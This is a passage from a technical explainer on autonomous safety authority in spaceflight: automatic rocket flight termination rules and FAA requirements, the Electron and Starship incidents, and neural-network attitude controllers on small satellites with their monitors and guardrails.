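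The unit could be checked this thoroughly only because it did so little. It could not dock the ship, repair a fault or choose a better route. This limit was acceptable for a cargo ship because moving away from the station and facing the Sun was nearly always safe. A monitor that had to keep steering, as in a capsule during re-entry, would need a much larger program and far more testing.

An independent monitor can also take control when nothing is wrong. An unnecessary avoidance manoeuvre would have used propellant, delayed the cargo and left the ship in a mode it might not have recovered from.

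## Automatic flight termination: rules under which software destroys a rocket

Some rockets carry an autonomous flight safety system. This software tracks the rocket's path, compares it with rules that people loaded before launch, and sets off explosives to destroy the rocket if it breaks one of them. The ATV's safety computer, by comparison, could only send the ship away from the station and turn it towards the Sun. Flight termination is regulated in more detail than any other kill condition in spaceflight, because a rocket that goes off course can kill people who have nothing to do with the launch.

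For decades, a safety officer on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket, using radar to track it and a radio transmitter to send the destruct command. Bull and Lanzi, in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, put the launch range's costs at about $500,000 for each attempt to launch an Atlas or Delta rocket, plus $200,000 for tests. They add that powerful radars had at times blocked the frequencies used for the destruct command.

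Software also reacts faster than a person. A NASA official told Aerospace America that a person might take three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard system needs milliseconds. When a Titan IV lost control about 40 seconds after lift-off in 1998, officers destroyed it at 45 seconds. Onboard software can also keep checking the flight after the rocket has passed below the horizon. Cape Canaveral relied on an officer to press a button until 2017, when a Falcon 9 flew from there with an autonomous system. Some Russian rockets were already ending their own flights by then, based on simple measurements such as pitch and yaw.

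### From a position reading to a destruct command

Bull and Lanzi describe a design that NASA had been developing since 2002. The software gets the rocket's position and speed from GPS receivers and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A GPS receiver can lose its signal in the engine's exhaust plume, while an inertial sensor needs no radio signal but becomes slowly less accurate. The software discards any reading that is corrupted, late or physically implausible, then compares the remaining sensors and rejects any that disagree with the main group. This works best with at least three sensors, because if there are only two and they disagree, there is no majority.

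The system has its own batteries and up to four processors, which check the readings and apply the rules separately. If a processor detects a violation, it sends an "arm" signal and then a "fire" signal. Two voting circuits compare the signals from all the processors before any signal reaches the explosives, so one broken processor cannot destroy the rocket or prevent its destruction. But an error in the program would affect every processor running it, as with the ATV's paired safety computers.

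The rules are in a file that people can read, and the launch company and the range's safety authority agree on them before the flight. There are four kinds:

- A threshold rule applies when a measurement passes a limit, for example because a stage has failed to ignite.
- A boundary rule applies when the rocket, or the place where it would land, leaves a permitted area on the map.
- A gate rule checks whether the rocket has crossed a line, which may be fixed or moving.
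- A "green-time" rule applies when the software has had no valid position for so long that the rocket could have reached a boundary.

*Autonomous Flight Safety System* (Ferrell, Santuro and colleagues, 2004) lists the same four kinds. The team also planned to let people override the software through ordinary command receivers while ranges got used to it. An earlier version had failed several times in 28 simulated scenarios, partly because of its decision logic and partly because of its operating system. The team then changed how the software stored the map.

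### A boundary rule in numbers

Most boundary rules depend on the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now. Suppose a rocket is 30 kilometres up and one kilometre from its planned track, climbing at 500 metres per second and drifting away from the track at 100 metres per second. If the engines stopped, it would coast upwards and then hit the ground after about 144 seconds, ignoring air resistance. In that time it would drift another 14.4 kilometres, so its impact point is 15.4 kilometres from the track. If the boundary is 15 kilometres from the track, the rocket has already broken the rule.

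NASA's software does not act on a single reading. A timer counts up while any rule is broken and down while none is, but never below zero. In this example, the system arms when the timer passes 0.3 seconds and fires when it passes 0.9:

| Time since the first violation | Impact point | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 s | Outside the boundary | Rises to 0.6 s, arming the system on the way |
| 0.6 to 0.8 s | Back inside | Falls to 0.4 s |
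| 0.8 to 1.3 s | Outside again | Rises to 0.9 s, and the system fires as it passes this value |

If the timer reset to zero whenever the rocket came back inside the boundary, a rocket that crossed back and forth in this rhythm would never trigger it. Because the timer counts down instead of resetting, the software can ignore a brief error but still respond to repeated ones.

The delay also determines how close the boundary can be to populated areas. If an impact point is moving towards a town at two kilometres per second and the whole system takes two seconds to act, the boundary has to be at least four kilometres from the town, plus room for the debris to spread. If an officer needed another three to five seconds, the boundary would have to be six to ten kilometres farther out, which could rule out some safe and useful routes.

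NASA flew two prototypes that were not connected to explosives. On a sounding rocket in 2006, one of the two processors had rules that even a normal flight would break, including one that required a third stage on a two-stage rocket. It issued a destruct command for each of the three planned violations, and the other processor issued none. In 2007 a prototype flew on SpaceX's Falcon 1, which failed to reach orbit, and both processors issued destruct commands. Telemetry showed that the rocket had broken a moving-gate rule, meant to detect a rocket that is failing without veering sideways.

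The second flight was a rare shadow trial in which a real emergency occurred. The software recognised this one failure, but the team had written the software's rules without coordinating with the launch range, so the flight did not test whether its decisions would have matched those of the safety officers.

### How US rules set the limits

Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers commercial launches licensed by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), which the agency still lists as active, explains one way to comply with Part 450's section on flight abort, and companies may propose others. "Abort" includes actions short of destruction, such as shutting down the engines or having a pilot land elsewhere.

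The required strength of the safety system depends on conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or injure if it happened. Analysts calculate this number for areas the operator does not control, assuming the rocket has no safety system.

| Average casualties if the failure happens | Safety system required |
|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | Highly reliable system, under section 450.145 |
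| 0.001 to 0.01 | System that meets the less strict section 450.143 |
| Less than 0.001 | None on this ground |

A company can also avoid the requirement by showing that the rocket is reliable enough. The middle category mostly covers launches from remote places or over thinly populated regions. A Federal Register (2025) notice calls the systems in this category "reduced reliability" systems, but they still have to be robust. The text in force in February 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, requires a design in which no credible fault can increase the risk to the public.

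Engineers derive the limits by first working out which flight paths could still achieve something useful. They then model how the rocket could leave those paths, where it or its debris would land, and how long the system would take to act. The limits must trigger termination before a failed flight increases the danger to the public. If the rocket is already over people, analysts have to compare the risk of destroying it with the risk of letting it fly on, and choose the less risky option.

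Some limits are gates, or checks that a rocket must pass to keep flying. Before a rocket crosses a populated coast, for example, the system checks that its speed, tank pressure and other critical measurements are within the expected ranges. If they are not, the system ends the flight over the sea, even if the rocket is still on course. The final gate before orbit should check that the rocket can reach an orbit whose lowest point is above 70 nautical miles (about 130 kilometres), because a rocket that falls short could come down almost anywhere.

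The system also has to end the flight before it loses the ability to do so. If engineers have qualified it only up to a certain level of vibration, the rules have to make it end the flight before vibration exceeds that level.

### How a company proves reliability

For the highly reliable category, the FAA accepts RCC 319, a standard from the Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges. Each company agrees an adapted version with the agency before applying for a licence. In its risk calculations, the company may then assume the system works 99.9 per cent of the time, but it must include the harm from failures in the remaining 0.1 per cent.

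The older rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. To show this by testing alone, a company would need about 3,000 consecutive successful terminations. Because that many tests would be impractical, the rules relied on analysis, including a search for any single fault that could disable the system. Such a prediction can be useful, but it depends on the analysts knowing what counts as success, and Starship later gave good reason to doubt that they did.

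Software has separate requirements. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) explains that a company must identify the parts of its computing systems that affect safety and apply stricter requirements to the more critical ones.

### What an audit can use

Part 450 requires the company to write down, before launch, much of what an auditor would need. The licence application must explain how the system will evaluate each limit and abort rule in flight, including the measurements and numerical criteria. An auditor can therefore check the software's decision against a rule that nobody could rewrite after an accident.

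The auditor also needs the data that the software used. An explosion can destroy anything stored on board, so the rocket has to transmit this data beforehand. Bull and Lanzi note that a fully autonomous system does not need telemetry to work, but that telemetry would show the rocket's position and motion when the system acted or failed to act. A useful audit record would also contain each processor's vote, the rejected sensor readings and the state of the timer.

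After a mishap, the company must investigate itself under FAA oversight. It must follow a plan the FAA has already approved, identify the root causes and take steps to prevent a recurrence.

### Electron: a sound rocket destroyed

Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, the safety officials' tracking equipment temporarily lost contact with it. The officials, rather than onboard software, ended the flight because their procedures required it when tracking data was lost.

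Rocket Lab said in a statement published by SpaceNews that the rocket was working properly and on course for orbit. The fault was in a contractor's ground equipment, which turned radio signals into position data. Peter Beck, the company's chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box". The contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which uses extra bits to repair damaged ones, so much of the position data arrived corrupted.

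The investigators reviewed more than 25,000 channels of data over two months. Rocket Lab was investigating its own flight, but two pieces of evidence make its explanation convincing. The company's own receivers did not have the same loss, and the position data came out intact when the investigators replayed the raw radio recordings through correctly configured equipment. An operator can run this kind of test only if it keeps the raw recordings as well as the processed data.

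The company changed its procedures and made no major changes to the rocket. A broader remedy would have been to give the safety officials a second, independent source of position data. Good data were reaching the ground during the flight, but the people who had to decide were not receiving them.

Onboard software with the same rule would probably not have destroyed this Electron, because it would have read the rocket's sensors directly instead of relying on the badly configured receiver on the ground. It could still have wrongly destroyed the rocket if those sensors had failed.

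### Starship: a destruct command that worked too slowly

SpaceX launched Starship on its Super Heavy booster for the first time on 20 April 2023. Chief executive Elon Musk said that only 30 of the 33 engines were working at lift-off and that the rocket lost steering after 85 seconds. It later began to tumble. Foust writes in *Starship after the dust settles* that controllers then sent the destruct command, but the FAA (2023, in a letter) and SpaceX both say the autonomous system issued it. SpaceX adds that all the detonators fired as expected.

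Musk said soon after the flight that the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds after the command. Fortune (2023) gives the delay as nearly a minute. Musk said the explosives took far too long to rupture the tanks and that the rocket needed more detonating cord. He also thought the denser air lower down had helped break it up, so it is unclear how much the safety system contributed to the rocket's destruction.

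OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023) puts the explosion at about four minutes after lift-off. If the delay was 40 seconds, the command came almost two minutes after the rocket lost steering. The software was not necessarily slow, because a rule can let an uncontrolled rocket continue while its impact point is in a safe area. To judge the timing, an auditor would need the rule that triggered the command and the rocket's position at that moment. In autumn 2023, Aerospace America reported that no official public account explained exactly how the system should have worked or what had gone wrong.

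Under FAA guidance, the delay lasts until the action has taken effect, for example until the impact point stops moving. Hardware delays are typically less than a second, according to the guidance. By this measure, Starship's system was dozens of times too slow, even if the software and every detonator worked perfectly. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but a similar delay just after lift-off could have endangered spectators.

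SpaceX's investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceNews reported that the company had improved the system's reliability, and SpaceX installed a new system in the second Starship in mid-September. The FAA required evidence that SpaceX had carried out the corrective actions before it would change the licence to allow another flight. The agency cleared the flight in November.

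### False and missed terminations

When the tracking data stop, the rocket may be flying normally, may have already broken up, or may be heading for a town, and the system cannot determine which. A data-loss rule starts a countdown and destroys the rocket if valid data do not return in time.

Suppose the impact point is 30 kilometres from the nearest limit, and the worst credible turn would move it towards that limit at 1.5 kilometres per second. The impact point could reach the limit in 20 seconds. If the system takes 1.5 seconds to act, the countdown can last at most 18.5 seconds. If the limit is only six kilometres away, the countdown can last at most 2.5 seconds, and the system would destroy a sound rocket whose receiver needs five seconds to recover its signal.

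A longer countdown makes a false termination less likely but a missed one more likely. A second independent source of data reduces both risks, so adding one is usually better than repeatedly adjusting the countdown. The FAA advises companies to allow for expected gaps in the data while the rocket is on a normal path. If the rocket is already endangering people when the data stop, the FAA recommends waiting to destroy it until a normally flying rocket would have passed them.

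The choice also depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let p be the chance that a silent rocket is out of control, M the harm avoided by destroying it if it is, and F the harm caused by destroying it if it is not. Destruction is then the safer choice when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose an uncontrolled rocket would cause 0.01 casualties on average if it flew on, and destroying it would prevent almost all of them. Suppose also that debris from destroying a sound rocket would cause 0.0001 casualties on average, mainly on ships and aircraft. Destruction is then safer once the probability that the rocket is out of control exceeds about 1 per cent, so a good rule could destroy 99 sound rockets for every uncontrolled one. The calculation leaves out the cost of the rocket because the FAA's abort rules exist to protect the public. To lose fewer sound rockets under such a rule, a company has to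 make data losses rarer.

People can also choose not to terminate a flight. In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. It carried a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer told Aerospace America that China had not used it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggested hundreds. With an automatic rule, nobody would have had to make that choice during the emergency, but somebody would still have had to decide beforehand how to weigh the buildings against the village.

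### Why the same rule would be wrong for a satellite

Fragments of a rocket destroyed early in its ascent fall back to Earth within minutes, but fragments of a satellite can stay in orbit for years and hit other spacecraft, whether or not the satellite was faulty. Destroying a faulty satellite may therefore do more harm than leaving it alone. In that case M is negative, and no value of p can justify destroying the satellite.

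Loss of contact is also much weaker evidence of danger in orbit than during launch, because satellites routinely lose contact between ground station passes. A countdown as short as those used for rockets would destroy healthy satellites on their first day.

The FAA's guidance reflects part of this difference by ruling out any abort for loss of data once a rocket has reached orbit. The safety system's authority to abort for that reason thus ends at orbit, as Nauka's authority to back away should have ended when it docked. Before orbit, the rules require an abort if a rocket meant for orbit cannot reach a safe one, because it might otherwise fall on a populated area.

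For a satellite, a loss-of-data rule can put the spacecraft into safe mode and withdraw permission to fire the engines. A false alarm then means losing some observing time or delaying a manoeuvre, so the operator can set a cautious limit. The rule needs an exception for a satellite that is manoeuvring to avoid a collision, because stopping the engines then could cause the collision.

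## Neural networks in control of two small satellites

Since October 2025, operators have let neural networks decide how two small satellites turn in orbit. The University of Würzburg flew the first network on its satellite InnoCube, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced the second in July 2026. People can read a flight termination system's rules before launch, but a neural network learns its rules by trial and error and stores them as thousands of numbers. Engineers therefore cannot check its decisions by reading the program.

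Each network had authority only over where its satellite pointed. A bad choice could cut solar power, turn an antenna away from Earth or expose a sensor to the Sun, but it could not send the satellite into another orbit.

### How InnoCube's network turns the satellite

InnoCube is a 3U CubeSat, a satellite built from three 10-centimetre cubes in a row. It weighs 4.2 kilograms and has orbited at an altitude of about 520 kilometres since January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other.

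*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that controls these wheels. Once a second, the network takes in 39 numbers and outputs a torque for each of the three wheels.

| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Difference between the actual and desired attitude, now and a second ago | 8 |
| Error in the satellite's rotation rate, now and a second ago | 6 |
| Wheel speeds, now and a second ago | 6 |
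| Error in the wheel speeds, now and a second ago | 6 |
| Earth's magnetic field, now and a second ago | 6 |
| Strength of the field, and its combination with the wheel speeds | 4 |
| The last wheel command | 3 |

The network can infer how the satellite is responding from two successive states and the command between them. The calculation takes 38 milliseconds on a 40-megahertz microcontroller, which leaves time to spare before the next decision.

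The team trained the network by reinforcement learning. A program tried wheel commands in a simulator and received a score after each one. It earned a high score for bringing the satellite within about one degree of the target and a smaller one for moving it closer, and lost points for moving it away. The last stage of training took a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight at one decision a second. The team also varied the simulated satellite's mass distribution, sensor errors and starting rotation so that the network would not depend on one set of conditions.

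Before the first test in orbit, the project tightened its safety limits so that the satellite must not rotate faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. The existing network had trained without such a limit and might have exceeded it on a long turn. The team therefore changed the scoring after launch and trained the network further, with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second. It also penalized abrupt changes of command, because the network might otherwise have learned to avoid the first penalty by jerking the wheels back and forth.

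Penalties make a violation unlikely, but the network can still cause one in a situation that its training didn't cover, so the team also put a separate monitor on board.

### The Safety Cage

The monitor, called the Safety Cage, runs alongside the control software. It receives all of the attitude system's telemetry, including raw sensor readings, wheel speeds, rotation rates and reports of anomalies, and compares them with limits that operators set by radio command. If a value exceeds its limit, the following happens:

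1. The attitude software disables the active controller.
2. It enters an idle state, in which it sends no commands to the wheels or to the magnetic coils that help control the satellite.
3. After a set time, it switches off the wheels to save power.
4. The satellite stays idle until an operator resets and reconfigures it.

The software also reduces any wheel torque command above the limit to that limit before it reaches the motor. Operators relaxed some of the limits soon after the first test.

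| Quantity | First limit | Later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed, the two short axes | 1,000 rpm | 1,500 rpm |
| Wheel speed, the long axis | 500 rpm | 700 rpm |
| Change in wheel speed | 50 rpm per second | 100 rpm per second |
| Rotation of the satellite, each axis | 20° per second | 20° per second |

The team was mainly worried about a fast spin, which could strain the flexible antennas, weaken the radio link and reduce power from the solar panels. Based on figures from Djebko and colleagues, a wheel at maximum momentum could spin InnoCube about its long axis at roughly 175 degrees per second.

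The limits on wheel speed prevent most of this regardless of what the network does. If the satellite and the wheel both start at rest, running the long-axis wheel at 500 rpm turns the satellite at about 17 degrees per second, and running it at 700 rpm turns it at about 24. The original 500 rpm limit was therefore enough to keep the satellite below 20 degrees per second from such a start. After raising the limit to 700 rpm, the project also needed the Safety Cage to monitor the rotation rate.

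Ground operators could not have done this check themselves, because at the later torque limit a faulty network could spin the satellite up from rest to 20 degrees per second in about six seconds.

The idle state works as a fallback because InnoCube has solar panels on all four long sides and collects enough power even when it tumbles. But idling does not stop an existing rotation, and switching off the wheels can even cause one, because a slowing wheel passes its momentum to the satellite. The speed limits also help here by restricting how much momentum the wheels can hold when the power goes off.

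The Safety Cage is less independent than the safety computer on Europe's cargo ship. The cage is part of the same attitude software as the network and uses the same sensors, so a frozen processor or a faulty gyroscope could disable both. An operator could also upload a wrong limit. These risks are reasonable on a small satellite that is safe while tumbling, but would not be on a vehicle approaching a space station.

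No experiment triggered the Safety Cage, so the flights provide little evidence that it would work. Operators could test it without new software by setting the rotation limit below the rate that an ordinary turn requires, much as NASA tested its flight termination prototype in 2006.

### From 12 supervised minutes to 15 unsupervised ones

During the first experiments, InnoCube could not yet run a stored list of commands, so operators had to send each command live during passes of about 12 minutes at most. In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the earlier version of the network turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds and held it within a degree for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded period. Operators were in contact throughout and could have sent a command to stop it.

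Once stored commands worked, the project let the network run outside passes, but limited each run to 15 minutes for safety and power reasons. This limit was a simple form of expiry for the network's authority, and operators had to schedule a new experiment to restore it.

The team had originally planned to test a second network, trained to control the magnetic coils, which can gradually slow the wheels. That test would have taken more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), too long for the short sessions, so the team flew only the wheel controller.

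Another experimental system uses a separate computer to enforce the time limit. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a payload for testing software, including software that trains in orbit. The spacecraft's flight computer controls the payload's power, which usually stays on for less than an hour. Cutting the power from outside is a stronger safeguard than a timer within the experimental software, because it works even if that software has crashed or stopped responding to commands.

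### The network against the ordinary controller

InnoCube already had a conventional controller, which calculates torque from a formula with two parts. One turns the satellite towards its target in proportion to the error, and the other slows the rotation in proportion to its speed. In December 2025 the team tested both controllers on the same two series of turns. A turn counted as successful if the error stayed below one degree on all three axes for at least 15 seconds.

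| | Seven turns, mostly identical | Six different turns |
|---|---|---|
| Network, successful turns | 7 | 6 |
| Conventional controller, successful turns | 3 | 2 |
| Error limit at which the conventional controller passed every turn | 1.8° | 2.0° |
| Network, average time to settle in orbit | 66 s | 87 s |
| Network, average time to settle in simulation | 34 s | 50 s |

These results show that a network trained entirely in simulation can control a real satellite, but not that networks control satellites better than formulas do. The conventional controller only had to meet the needs of InnoCube's original mission, the stricter of which was an accuracy of 17 degrees. Nobody had tuned it for one degree, the threshold that decided the comparison, whereas the network had trained for that threshold. Djebko and colleagues therefore present the conventional controller only as a reference, and they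 note that its movements were smoother. To compare the two fairly, engineers would have to tune both to the same target.

The sample is also small. With 13 successes in 13 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Another weakness is that the team calculated the satellite's attitude only from its gyroscopes, which measure rotation. InnoCube has no star tracker, the camera many satellites use to find their absolute attitude. The network and its examiners therefore relied on the same readings. If the gyroscopes had an undetected error of 0.02 degrees per second, the true attitude would drift by 2.4 degrees in two minutes while the data still showed success. This matters little when comparing two controllers that share the same sensors. But to certify that a telescope was pointing at its target, an auditor would need an outside reference, as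 the DART investigators did.

### Telling a slow wheel from a false reading

The wheels behaved worse in orbit than in the simulator. After power-on, a wheel might not respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the three wheels did not start together. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes failed to respond. The speed readings could also jump by more than 150 rpm when the wheel's real speed had hardly changed.

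Telemetry let the team separate these faults. On 8 December, the network twice ordered a wheel to speed up, and each time the wheel did not respond for several seconds. The command had already changed, so the delay was in the wheel. On 15 December, the reading for another wheel jumped by about 185 rpm, but the satellite's attitude stayed the same, so the reading was false. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, credits the diagnosis to this comparison of commands, wheel speeds and attitude. Attitude data alone would have shown only that the satellite responded late, and a reader might have blamed the network.

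False readings could also trigger the Safety Cage unnecessarily. If the reading for a wheel turning at 520 rpm jumped by 185 rpm, the wheel would appear to exceed a 700 rpm limit. Without a persistence filter, the monitor would then end a sound experiment.

The team did not update the simulator with the wheels' real behaviour and retrain the network, because it wanted to test whether the network could handle conditions it had not been trained on. The network handled them, but took about twice as long to settle as in the simulation. For an operational satellite, correcting the simulator would usually be better.

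Djebko and colleagues have put the telemetry from their manoeuvres online, so outsiders can check the settling times and errors. Fully auditing individual decisions is harder because the published data contain one sample every two seconds, while the network made a decision every second, each based on two states one second apart. To rerun the network, an outsider would have to estimate the missing state.

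### A network that chooses where to point

The AFRL network flew on a 6U CubeSat, twice the size of InnoCube. It chose waypoints (here, attitudes for the satellite to adopt), and the ordinary control system carried out the turns. InnoCube's network worked at a lower level, controlling the wheels. The AFRL work grew out of the laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) research programme, which had developed networks and safeguards for satellites in simulation.

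In the task described in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), the network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a direction set by the mission and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. For a satellite that keeps its orientation relative to the Earth, the Sun's direction changes during each orbit, so a sensor direction that is safe now may not be safe 20 minutes later.

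Before the flight, the team tested the network in stages that were each more realistic than the last:

- It ran thousands of simple simulations based on textbook physics, including tests that searched for situations in which the network would fail.
- It ran more detailed simulations with a model of the actual satellite.
- It ran ten tests on the flight processor, connected to a simulated satellite.
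- It ran eight tests that added a twin of the satellite's attitude-control board.

In this test, the network's output changed the simulated satellite's state, and that new state supplied the next input, whereas many processor tests only play recorded data into the software and check that it runs. This closed loop can reveal the cumulative effects that shadow mode misses.

The ten processor tests uncovered two faults. The network issued waypoints too often, leaving the satellite too little time to settle between turns, and there was an error in calculating the waypoint commands. The first fault involved timing and the second the link between the network and the spacecraft, where a simple simulation is least realistic. Similarly, most of Remote Agent's ground runs used simulators that could not reproduce the conditions in which it later stalled.

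The flight data closely matched the ground tests, and the attitude error was usually less than five degrees. The team produced this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's real starting conditions. It is good evidence that the simulators represent the satellite well, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the flight accurately beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) consider such prediction nearly impossible because nobody can know the starting conditions precisely enough. The hardware tests did not yet include deliberate sensor or wheel failures.

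### A correct alarm and a safe controller

The satellite carried a watchdog called BetterNet, which estimates the chance that the satellite will meet both requirements, pointing at the target and avoiding the Sun. It bases this estimate on the intermediate values that the neural network calculates between its inputs and its output. To build the watchdog, engineers ran the network through simulated flights, recorded these values and fitted a statistical model that linked them to success or failure. BetterNet also gives an outlier score, which rises when the situation differs from the simulated flights and the estimate is therefore less reliable.

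On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The watchdog therefore gave at most 350 seconds' warning of a real failure. A practical alarm would give less, because it would sound only after the prediction had fallen below some threshold. The outlier score stayed low, so the watchdog was working in familiar conditions.

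But the satellite missed its pointing target because the Sun was approaching the mission direction, and the network correctly steered the sensor away to protect it, giving up the observation. If an operator had made the falling prediction a kill condition, the alarm would have removed a controller that was behaving safely.

In some positions no controller could meet both requirements. A sensor within 30 degrees of the mission direction can be at most 30 degrees farther from the Sun than that direction is. If the Sun is 10 degrees from the mission direction, the sensor can be at most 40 degrees from the Sun, which is less than the required 45. The two requirements conflict whenever the Sun is less than 15 degrees from the mission direction, so an auditor should calculate that angle first.

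The wrong fallback could have made matters worse. If the alarm had stopped the network at 900 seconds and the satellite had then kept its orientation relative to the Earth, the Sun could have moved by up to 22 degrees relative to the satellite in the next 350 seconds of its 95-minute orbit, possibly into the sensor's exclusion zone.

If one score covers both pointing and Sun avoidance, the operator cannot tell whether a drop means a lost observation or a threatened instrument. With separate scores, the operator could leave the network in control and reschedule the observation if only the pointing score fell. If the Sun-avoidance score fell, the operator would be justified in switching to a backup controller. A high outlier score would be a reason to trust neither prediction and rely on direct limits, such as the measured angle to the Sun.

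One flight also gives little evidence of how often the watchdog is right. To set a threshold, an operator needs to know how many times the prediction fell but no failure followed, and how many failures came without warning.

The watchdog could not intervene on this flight because, as AFRL (2026) reports, both it and the guardrails ran in shadow mode. AFRL introduces them as measures to ensure the mission's safety, which overstates their part. The short duration of the test, which AFRL says took place within a single orbit, was a more practical protection.

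### Kinds of guardrail

A watchdog raises an alarm, while a guardrail changes what the satellite does. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) leave the performance of this flight's guardrails to a later paper but explain the main designs. Engineers must make three choices.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| How to intervene | Switching: replace the command with one from a backup | Filtering: change the command only as much as necessary |
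| What the backup can do | Recovery: prevent a particular harm | Reversionary: carry on with the mission as well |
| How to detect danger | Explicit: test the satellite's state against a formula | Implicit: predict its path and check whether it stays within limits |

InnoCube's Safety Cage is a switching guardrail with explicit limits, and its recovery action is to switch to an idle state. If it switched to the conventional controller instead, it would be reversionary, and the satellite could finish its turn. This would help if the network performed badly but not if a sensor failed, because the conventional controller uses the same wheels and gyroscopes. InnoCube also clips its wheel commands, which is a very basic form of filtering.

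Implicit monitoring suits limits that are hard to express as a formula. A satellite approaching another may be at a safe distance and still be moving too fast to stop. An implicit monitor can calculate where the satellite would go if the backup took over now, and intervene while the backup can still avoid a collision. The method needs an accurate model of the satellite and more computing.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, set out the mathematics that STARS used. Engineers write each limit as a function h that is zero or positive when the satellite obeys it. The safe set contains all the states in which every h is at least zero. A switching guardrail then follows this rule:

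command sent = the network's command, if the predicted path stays in the safe set; otherwise the backup's command

A filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. It looks for the command closest to the network's, subject to a condition for each limit:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero at the limit and grows with the margin. The satellite may approach the limit quickly when it is far away, but the permitted speed of approach falls as the margin shrinks and reaches zero at the limit.

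### A Sun filter in numbers

The following illustration uses the flight's 45-degree Sun limit. It assumes a filter that can directly adjust the satellite's turning rate, whereas the network on this flight commanded waypoints.

Let h be the angle in degrees between the sensor and the Sun, minus 45, and suppose a filter requires dh/dt to be at least −0.1h per second. At 50 degrees from the Sun, h is 5, so the angle may shrink by no more than 0.5 degrees per second. If the network commands a turn that would shrink the angle by 0.8 degrees per second, the filter reduces the rate to 0.5.

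| Angle to the Sun | Margin h | Fastest permitted approach | Result of a command for 0.8° per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65° | 20° | 2.0° per second | 0.8° per second, unchanged |
| 53° | 8° | 0.8° per second | 0.8° per second, unchanged |
| 50° | 5° | 0.5° per second | 0.5° per second |
| 47° | 2° | 0.2° per second | 0.2° per second |
| 45° | 0° | 0 | No further approach |

If the network kept commanding 0.8 degrees per second, the margin would fall from 5 degrees to 1.8 after ten seconds and 0.7 after twenty, and would keep shrinking without reaching zero. A switching guardrail with a five-second lookahead would instead allow the full 0.8 degrees per second down to 49 degrees, then hand control to a backup that might turn the sensor away and end the observation.

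The filter also has to account for the Sun's apparent movement, which can reach about 0.06 degrees per second in a 95-minute orbit. When the margin is below 0.6 degrees, this movement alone can reduce it faster than the rule permits. The filter then has to turn the satellite away from the Sun, even if the network has commanded no turn.

The result assumes that the filter has a correct measurement of the Sun's direction, that the satellite slows down almost at once when ordered, and that the filter runs often enough. With this rule, a satellite that held the permitted rate for ten seconds without an update would use up its whole margin.

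Limits can also conflict. When the battery is nearly empty, the solar panels may need to face the Sun while the sensor must not, and no command satisfies both conditions. Hobbs and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype control screen that lets an operator rank the limits, change their values and turn them off. Such changes alter the software's authority, so an auditor needs to know which settings were in force when the guardrail acted.

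### Guarding a network that only sets waypoints

For the network that AFRL flew, a guardrail at the waypoint level would have less precise control. It could switch to a backup or adjust the waypoints, for example by moving one from 40 to 45 degrees away from the Sun. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) note that such guardrails tend to intervene more often than necessary and cannot directly enforce limits on torque or speed.

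Checking the waypoints alone is also unsafe. Suppose the sensor points 60 degrees to the left of the Sun and the next waypoint is 60 degrees to the right. Both directions are permitted, but the shortest turn between them sweeps the sensor across the Sun. A guardrail has to check the path as well, or run at a lower level, where it can change the turning rate as in the numerical example. On a satellite with parts from several suppliers, the company that writes the guardrail may not have access to that level.

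### Teaching the limits instead of enforcing them

Some researchers try to replace the guardrail by training the network to stay within limits. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a simulated refuelling spacecraft under 17 limits, including an approach corridor and a maximum closing speed. The further the spacecraft strayed beyond a limit, the more likely the training run was to end early. The finished network would fly without a supervising monitor.

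The neural network broke the limits at about a third of the rate of a conventional controller, but it captured its target in only 79 per cent of the simulated runs, whereas the conventional controller succeeded in all of them. Training reduced the violations but did not eliminate them, so a rule that must never be broken still needs a guardrail.

The STARS researchers found that a network trained with a guardrail switched on could come to depend on it to get out of risky situations, unless training penalized the network each time the guardrail intervened. If an operator later disabled the guardrail, such a network would never have learned to stay safe on its own.

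Mathematical proof would be better than either method where it is possible. The STARS team and researchers at Stanford proved that, in a simplified two-dimensional docking problem with few inputs, a spacecraft controlled by a neural network would always reach its target from anywhere within a set region and would never hit it too fast. Hobbs and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that current methods of proof do not extend to more complicated systems, which is why STARS relied on guardrails.

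### When the network can be replaced or retrained

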